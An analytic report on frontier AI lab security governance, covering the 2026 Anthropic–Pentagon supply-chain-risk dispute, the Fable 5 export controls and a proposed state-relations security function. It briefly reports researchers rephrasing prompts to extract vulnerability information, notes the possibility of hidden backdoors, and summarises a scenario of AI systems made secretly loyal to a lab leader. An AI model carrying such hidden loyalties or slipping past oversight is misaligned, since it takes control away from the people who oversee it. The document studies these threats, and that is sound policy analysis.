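These laws mostly require labs to describe their security and do what they have described. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), considers how to make labs meet a common standard. It examines seven American systems for enforcing security in other industries. The systems that worked had clear requirements, checks, penalties and a capable organisation in charge. When any of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

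Mitch and colleagues then sketched three systems for AI, along with a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Model | Who must comply | Checks and penalties | Security achieved | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections and government hacking tests; fines or suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs that want to sell to the US government | Outside audits; loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
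| Industry certification | Labs that choose to join | Outside audits; loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements, since none of the three systems existed for AI when it published them. Government standards offer the best chance of defending labs against other states, but they would need a new law from Congress and would cost the industry most. Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because it works through purchasing rules, though a lab that found the requirements too strict could stop selling to the government. An industry body would know the technology better than a new regulator, but might set easy standards to keep its members.

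Voluntary cooperation could still give labs support they cannot easily get on their own, such as intelligence about attackers, government hacking tests and help with vetting staff. It would do little for a CISO who has lost an argument about a launch date. Under binding standards, the CISO could warn colleagues that weakening a control might force the lab to suspend operations, and the chief executive would find it much harder to overrule the CISO.

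## How labs handle pressure from governments

The US government can put heavy pressure on a lab without passing a new security law. In 2026 it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, declared the company a supply chain risk, and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for all customers. Anthropic challenged the first two measures in court and has so far won one case and lost the other.

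### The dispute over military use

Until late 2025 Anthropic was on good terms with the US military. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts the two sides mostly agreed on.

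Military users had a version called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to comply because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

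In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

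The argument became public in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut it out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

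### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence.

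Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these estimates for its lawsuit, so it had reason to choose high figures, but the government offered no evidence against them.

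OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a lab that refuses a government's terms can lose the work to a competitor without preventing the use it objected to.

### The government's reasons

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. His other complaints were that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told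 the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In the lawsuit, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. That is possible in principle, and testing might miss a well-hidden backdoor. But the same is true of other suppliers, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

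The government's argument about reliability is stronger. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. An officer who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will not refuse halfway through. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but it does not explain why a company that sells to the army should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as accounting.

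### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, in a federal district court in California and in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
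| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the measures | The Pentagon may keep excluding Anthropic |

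Lin had provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, that the government should have given the company a hearing first, and that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. That law did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott a company. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies, although she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government remains free to choose other AI suppliers.

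The appeals court considered only the designation under the 2018 law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, even though it had done so openly and in good faith. The court also accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and so could act before hearing Anthropic's objections. The judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

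The evidence of unreliability was thin. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's alleged statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The refusals were probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which Lin also discussed. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the court asked only whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, and deferred to it on national security.

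Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, such as sabotage, which the law mentions alongside it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating after Amodei had publicly criticised its position. The appeals court took this as a sign that officials acted because the talks had failed, not because of what he said. Lin pointed out that no one in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She thought officials might have been willing to make a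 quiet deal after making an example of the company.

Both courts could be partly right, because they were judging different measures. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon would exclude Claude from its own systems, but not easily why every military contractor would have to boycott Anthropic, or why Hegseth dwelt on the company's arrogance and ideology in his announcement.

### What remains in force

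The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott, and other agencies cannot act on Trump's order. Even the narrower exclusion may drive away Anthropic customers it was not meant to affect. A contractor whose personnel software uses Claude, for example, may have trouble telling whether the model plays a part in its defence work. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products altogether.

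On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a brief in support. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and looked for reasons afterwards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing and said the case raised no broadly important legal question, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

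Full courts rarely grant such requests, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that this court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The petition appears to still be pending.

The case seems to have more wider importance than the government claims. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a large part of what AI safety teams do. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can treat such training as a supply chain risk if it interferes with something the military wants. The ruling could also apply to ordinary software. The National Law Review suggests that a supplier might count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

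### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) by AllMind, a company that sells financial research tools. Mythos 5 came back only for selected US organisations.

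The government's reasons are known mainly from the press. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media reports that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that they told the White House. According to some reports, the researchers had told Anthropic first. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells competing models, so observers disagreed about whether it was alarmed or was glad to delay a competitor.

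Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, that described the ability as normal for any model that can write secure code. If they were right, restricting two models from one company would have done little to stop attackers and would have deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own code. The government may have had other, unpublished evidence. Chris Wysopal, a signatory, complained that outsiders could not see how it had reached its decision.

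A department other than the Pentagon issued the order and withdrew it within three weeks. There is no good evidence that the order continued the Pentagon dispute, although Hegseth responded to it by saying that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but it complied with the Commerce Department's order at once and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against it. Going to court would probably have been too slow. In March, Anthropic had needed 17 days to get its first injunction, about as long as the whole shutdown in June.

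OpenAI faced some of the same pressure and initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that June had set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The article concludes that labs now face a licensing system in practice. A lab that has seen a competitor's models taken offline is unlikely to treat such a request as optional.

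### What Anthropic tells investors

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when the company's revenue was $4.6 billion, the contracts were worth under $46 million. Anthropic could afford to lose them, but its estimate of billions in lost revenue depended on private companies dropping Claude to protect their own government business.

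Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's attitude to the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners. Before its own listing, SpaceX warned investors that it could lose existing and future business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Anthropic's warning is broader, even though SpaceX depends far more on government contracts.

Anthropic cites Trump's order, the Pentagon's designation and the export controls as examples of government actions that could hurt its business. It says the first two may cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", and that measures like the export controls could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such measures could damage its reputation even if it eventually won. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human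 extinction* that the listed risks also include the reputation of Amodei, whom Hegseth had attacked by name.

A prospectus is meant to list what could go wrong, so listing a risk does not show that the company expects it to happen. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include hackers working for foreign states and outsiders who press employees to hand over data. The warnings about the US government carry more weight than most because they describe events that had already happened.

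So far the damage is hard to see in Anthropic's growth. The company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. The appeals court mentioned Anthropic's rapidly rising valuation when it doubted that the designation had hurt the company's reputation. But Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures from late March, so these figures are weak evidence of what a full ban and boycott would have done.

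### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

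These demands are less dramatic than a ban, but they involve more of the company. Lawyers have to answer them using records that safety and security staff wrote for other purposes. If a lab publicly says a safeguard works well while its engineers write to each other that it doesn't, the FTC could treat the difference as deception. That risk gives labs a reason to describe their safeguards accurately in public, but it could also make staff reluctant to write down their doubts, which would make problems harder to fix.

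The government was also friendly to Anthropic at times. Amodei had dinner with Trump at the end of September, within days of the appeals court's ruling. That week he also joined other AI chief executives at the White House to sign a commitment to self-regulation, and Reuters reported the FTC's investigation. A lab that improves its relations with the president may still face hostility from the Pentagon and investigation by a regulator.

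### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

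On 2 December, before the public knew of the discovery, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker, who can fix it before attackers hear of it. No single company can fix a weakness in an algorithm that much of the internet uses, so it made sense for the labs to tell a government that sets standards and can warn critical networks. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, and the labs cannot control whether it uses the weaknesses to do so. Their customers abroad have to trust both the labs and the US government.

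Anthropic had shared sensitive information with the government before. It briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before releasing the model outside the company in April 2026, a month after the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security. The NSA and NASA began using the model around that time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Lin saw this cooperation as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a lab can keep working with some agencies while suing others.

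### The people who do this work

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer since August 2026, reports to Daniela Amodei, the president. His job covers the US government and the other countries where the company is expanding, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard. He previously led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he co-chaired a task force on national security and nuclear proliferation. He also worked in Barack Obama's White House, which may count against him with the Trump administration. Oren Cass, a conservative policy thinker and a friend of his, expects him to be open to the administration's views.

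Cuéllar left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. He knows the company well from serving on the trust, but he now works for the executives it is supposed to hold to account.

Anthropic is also building a team to deal with candidates in the 2028 presidential election. Its Political Programs lead will offer both parties' candidates briefings on AI, prepare executives to meet them and run the company's political funding, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, had not seen a company set up such a formal programme before. He thought the aim was to shape regulation or stave it off. Shaping it is the more plausible aim, because Anthropic has publicly asked for more regulation.

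Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, leads its global affairs team. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the team recently hired Jessica Schumer to cover states in the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs to cover the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan to work on state cyber defence policy. Lehane wants large states to adopt similar rules, which would serve as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. MacLellan has worked for several security companies, so he can discuss technical threats as well as legislation. OpenAI also has national security policy and strategic futures staff, but it is unclear how they divide the work with Lehane's team.

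### How this differs from lobbying and security

Lobbying usually takes months or years and aims to change rules for many companies, but in the conflicts of 2026 the government made demands of one company and gave it days to respond. Political contacts could help Anthropic get a meeting, but it needed engineers to determine whether it could switch off Claude on a military network and whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than competing models. It also needed lawyers to present the answers in court.

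These conflicts also required decisions that a lobbyist cannot make. Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the February meeting with Hegseth. Accepting Hegseth's terms would have meant dropping limits that Anthropic considered essential to its purpose, so Amodei, as chief executive, had to decide.

Security staff can treat a foreign intelligence service as an attacker and try to keep it out, whether it breaks into the network or recruits an employee, but a lab has to obey the US government's lawful orders or challenge them in court. Security staff also rely on the government for things such as facility clearances, intelligence about attackers and help from the FBI.

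The two kinds of work still affect each other. An order that bars foreign nationals from a model could also apply to a lab's own researchers, many of whom are not US citizens. Security staff would have to enforce it by changing who can log in to what. In the cryptography case, security staff would have had to keep the findings secret while others decided whom to tell. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a procedure for who takes charge when a government order, a technical dispute and a security problem happen at the same time.

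## Should political and state-relations risk be a fourth security function?

State-relations risk is the risk that a government harms a lab by coercing it, turning hostile to it, favouring it or a competitor, or recruiting its employees. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several departments each handle part of this risk. A lab could instead assign it to a fourth protective function, alongside AI safety, cyber security and corporate security. That function would protect the lab's ability to make its own decisions, including decisions about safety.

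Nobody appears to have publicly proposed making political and state-relations risk a fourth security function at a private lab. The nearest proposal, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), is for a "Geopolitics Division" within a single project to build artificial general intelligence, with no competing companies. The division would follow adversaries' progress and write response plans for events such as threats of military action, the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The case for such a function at a private lab has to draw on writing about how companies in general handle geopolitics and how states may take control of AI.

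A government can lawfully stop a lab from operating normally, and the argument for a fourth function is that someone needs to be responsible for that whole threat. The lab's existing teams each see only part of it. Policy staff deal with governments most often, but their job is to persuade officials, and planning for what happens if persuasion fails is different work.

### Soft nationalisation

Nationalisation usually means a state takes ownership of a company. In soft nationalisation, the company stays private, but the state gains a growing say over what it builds, whom it sells to and when. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States and expects it to proceed in stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It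 then sets conditions, such as limits on who may use a model. Later it draws the labs into its own operations through classified projects, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes.

Events have not followed that order. Claude was running in classified settings well before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, so the stages are more useful as a list of tools than as a timetable. The Cairo Review also names four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A lab will usually know about a dangerous new model before officials do, because its own safety team runs the tests. A test result can therefore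 serve as an early warning of political trouble if someone treats it as one.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on several years of technical work at a frontier lab to describe six levers a determined government could pull. It could redirect chips, electricity or whole data centres to a more obedient competitor, or force a lab to hand over datasets and training methods. It could offer loans and contracts with conditions attached, or use a lab's financial trouble to put its own people on the board. It could speed up some researchers' visas and delay others, and write regulations that happen to burden one company. Guards and firewalls are no help against any of these.

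The government often doesn't need legal authority to influence a release. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that labs give way to officials who lack it, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access under Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing a powerful model with selected organisations. Leicht expects the National Security Agency's early access to new models to have a similar effect. An agency that sees a model weeks before its release can raise concerns and prolong testing without issuing an order that the lab could challenge in court.

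Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, explains why a frontier lab under this kind of pressure can't move abroad. When he wrote, soon after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, the company had about a million chips coming online through one Amazon project, while all of Europe's public AI computing came to roughly 57,000 chips. Washington could also use export controls to cut a departing lab off from American computing. US sanctions cost the Chinese company Huawei an estimated $30 billion a year in smartphone losses, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why every company now needs a Chief Geopolitical Officer*. Huawei still had its home market to fall back on, which an American lab in trouble with Washington would not have.

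Heavy pressure on a lab could also destroy the capability the government wants from it. In jhallard's hypothetical case, the government forces a lab to train away a model's refusals. Employees stop working late, a few senior alignment researchers leave, and investors begin to price in political risk. The lab then struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

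Nothing like this has happened yet. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply during its disputes of 2026, but nobody had forced it to retrain a model. jhallard also expects researchers to lose power as labs automate research and depend on fewer people. A government can pressure 15 executives far more easily than 200 researchers who are free to leave. If jhallard is right, labs should plan while their staff still have some influence.

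### What each team sees

Both companies already employ people to think about governments. Anthropic's *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst* works in the physical security team, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security, and assesses geopolitical risks and threats from foreign states. Anthropic wants the analyst to contribute to risk decisions, regulatory strategy and incident response. Its *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead* runs the security intelligence programme and briefs executives during fast-moving events. But its *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* belonged to the national security policy team, which builds partnerships with security agencies in the US and abroad.

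OpenAI splits the work differently. Its *Technical Intelligence Analyst* belongs to a team that forecasts abuse, geopolitical risks and strategic threats to help make the company's products safer. Its protective intelligence analysts also follow geopolitics, but for Corporate Security. It is unclear whether anyone at either company is responsible for planning for a hostile act by the US government.

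*When geopolitics became a line-one problem*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an "ownership vacuum" in which government affairs, legal, compliance, supply chain and finance staff each own part of geopolitical risk and nobody puts the parts together. Anthropic's relationship with Amazon shows how this can matter at a lab. Amazon is an investor, a supplier and a competitor, and its researchers reportedly warned about Fable 5. A lab's finance, infrastructure, product and safeguards staff would each know about one part of this relationship. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, which would make the relationship political too.

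Policy staff have the best contacts, but people who succeed by keeping relations good may be slow to warn that relations are about to collapse. Friendly talks can also be misleading, as Emil Michael's optimistic message to Dario Amodei in March showed. McKinsey's *Upgrading corporate affairs for a new geopolitical era* notes that some governments now skip the usual consultations and announce policy on social media, which can catch corporate affairs teams by surprise. President Trump announced his order against Anthropic this way.

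Anthropic was partly prepared, since it sued within a week of the formal designation. But its blanket shutdown of two models in June suggests it was better prepared for a lawsuit than for an order that engineers had to carry out the same day.

### Chief geopolitical officers

Companies outside AI have been debating a similar post for years. In *The Chief Geopolitical Officer*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli and Lukacs (2024) propose that companies appoint an executive to tell senior management how political events may affect the business. They argue that risk officers tend to concentrate on audits, finance and law, and strategy officers on markets. The geopolitical officer would work out what a political change means for the company, and the chief security officer would turn that into measures to protect staff and assets. Because the geopolitical officer will sometimes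 have to give unwelcome advice, Rickli and Lukacs want the post to rank with other top executives and eventually to have a small team of experts.

The World Economic Forum compares the post of geopolitical officer with that of chief information security officer (CISO), which grew out of IT departments once cyber attacks began to worry boards. The comparison is limited because a CISO can revoke a login or take a server offline, while a geopolitical officer can mostly only advise.

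The World Economic Forum's white paper *Building Geopolitical Muscle* (2026), written with IMD Business School and Boston Consulting Group, draws on 56 interviews with executives at international companies, including Google. Fewer than 20% of the companies had a dedicated geopolitical unit, and more than half kept the work in government or corporate affairs. The paper found no single best structure, though closeness to the chief executive helped everywhere.

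Executives tend to emphasise their successes, and Boston Consulting Group sells advice to international businesses, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies organise the work than of whether it does any good. The consultancy's later survey, described in *From Crisis Reaction to Strategic Geopolitical Response* (Bhandari, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), found widespread commitment but unfinished work on forward planning. A lab would be creating the function to do that planning.

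Some companies in other industries set a financial threshold in advance, for example by creating a task force for any risk that could cost more than $500 million in operating profit. This practice would suit labs well and would be familiar, since they already use capability thresholds for their models. A lab could decide that certain people will always meet within the hour if an official threatens to use emergency powers or the lab receives an informal request to delay a release.

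The white paper defines geopolitics by its "cross-border and security dimensions", and most of its examples are tariffs, sanctions and wars. Anthropic's worst political shocks of 2026 came from its own government. An officer watching for trouble between states could easily have overlooked a contract dispute between an American company and the Pentagon. The paper's most useful case for a lab is an energy company whose nearly finished renewable project was stopped in one of its main markets. Its executives had to choose between suing and negotiating. They negotiated, and eventually got permission to restart. Anthropic had to make the same choice within hours in June.

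### Overlap with global affairs

A lab's global affairs staff could reasonably say that they already do this. The World Economic Forum cites Meta's vice president of global affairs as a forerunner of the chief geopolitical officer, even though it says that such an officer "is not an elevated government affairs director". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, held the Meta post until recently. Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is already closer to a strategist than to a conventional lobbyist, and the company could add contingency planning to his duties.

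That would be cheap and might be enough to make someone responsible for the risk, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. The person who negotiates with the Pentagon would also have to judge how likely the negotiations are to fail. Labs face a similar problem when the people who build a safeguard also test it. Separate analysts who report directly to the chief executive could challenge the negotiators' optimism without taking over the negotiations. Recruitment is also a problem. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global companies need to build geopolitical muscle. Here’s how*, government affairs departments tend to hire diplomats and policy specialists, while strategy departments hire consultants and analysts. Neither group is likely to know whether engineers can block one country's users at short notice.

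### Lobbying and secrecy

Security departments keep secrets for good reasons. If a lab moved its political work into its security department, it could give the same reasons for hiding ordinary lobbying.

Treating political risk as a security function could make a lab's policy work harder for the public to scrutinise. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal AI law the day after a White House executive order and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would write recent state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. Because the plan was public, the institute could produce a marked-up critique, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had put the same conclusions in a confidential threat assessment.

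Staff who plan for government pressure should therefore not lobby, and having such staff should not exempt any meeting, donation or proposal from disclosure. This would depart from the usual advice. Rickli and Lukacs want the geopolitical officer to build high-level relationships with officials, and the World Economic Forum includes policy advocacy in its list of decisions that need geopolitical advice. Lobbying would be part of an officer's job under those duties, and outsiders would have good reason to doubt that it was a security role.

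### Planning against an elected government

Some people think governments should have far more power over labs, and would see a unit like this as an obstacle. The essay *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a plan for surviving superintelligence is worthless if it fails when the head of a lab refuses to cooperate. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that voluntary commitments and individual company policies are not enough, and calls for lasting institutions and harmonised laws.

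But a lab can accept that governments should make the rules without agreeing to whatever an official demands. Unlike the rulings in Anthropic's two lawsuits, an official's request by phone to hold back a model is neither public nor open to appeal. Leicht thinks more state control is inevitable and wants to divide it among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators so that it isn't concentrated in the intelligence agencies.

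A state-relations unit could record every informal request from officials, ask for its legal basis, and report it to the board. The lab could also publish the number of requests it had received, where secrecy law allowed. These steps would make it harder for officials to exceed their legal powers, without reducing those powers.

The unit might still provoke the government. Leicht warns that public offers from Europe to host Anthropic would help the administration portray the company as disloyal, and would give Anthropic no bargaining power because everyone knows it cannot leave. He would like a sizeable minority of American labs' computing and business to move to allied democracies, but gradually and in close contact with Washington.

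Written plans can be risky because they may be leaked or subpoenaed. After the Pentagon's claims that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, a memo about cutting off a government customer would look like proof. The safest plans are therefore those a lab could show to the officials concerned, such as Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A lab could also show them plans to comply with an order quickly, challenge it in court or keep other customers connected, but not plans to hide a model from regulators or collect damaging information about officials.

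### Coups by lab leaders

A lab may also be a danger to the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use highly advanced AI to seize power, and lists leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to do so. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, but AI systems that obey one person could replace them.

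Forethought describes how this could start inside a lab. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the army eventually buys some of those successors. Executives could also keep the most powerful models for themselves and might justify this on security grounds. A state-relations unit could help them justify it, for example by advising that officials would overreact if they knew what a new model could do.

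These scenarios depend on AI that outperforms top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought considered such AI far beyond existing systems. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system show how fast hacking ability has grown since then. Secret loyalties would be most dangerous once governments and armies had handed much of their work to AI, so labs and governments have some time to prepare.

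The danger is a reason to restrict the unit, but it may also be a reason to have one, because Forethought's list also includes heads of state. A president who wanted a model that put his orders above the law would have to get it from a lab, and the lab would need to have decided beforehand how to refuse. Forethought recommends contracts that let either the lab or the government veto especially dangerous projects. It also recommends independent boards, dividing development work among several teams, and security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass.

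A unit that reports only to the chief executive could not provide that kind of check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives its Geopolitics Division the job of planning for the risk of internal power grabs, but employees can hardly investigate the person they work for. Non-executive directors, such as those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, or internal auditors who answer to the board should do that instead. These directors should also see the unit's plans and its record of government requests. If jhallard is right that automation will concentrate power in a few executives, this outside check will matter more each year.

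### Four ways to organise it

Rickli and Lukacs recommend a separate team under its own executive. It would have the authority to contradict other departments and no stake in a particular negotiation or launch. But it would also be one more group asking colleagues for information, and it could lose touch with the technical work. According to the World Economic Forum's white paper, the mining company Rio Tinto at first relied on general political advisers, who had good conversations with the business units but seldom told them anything they could act on.

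Another option is to put a unit for political and state-relations risk under the executive in charge of security. ASIS International's *The Chief Security Strategist in an Age of Uncertainty* argues that chief security officers, who once worried mainly about theft and robbery, now have to understand geopolitics. Anthropic already has a geopolitical analyst in security, close to the staff who investigate insiders. But security staff look for attackers, and may come to see their own government as one. This arrangement would also be harder to adopt at OpenAI, where cyber security and corporate security are separate departments.

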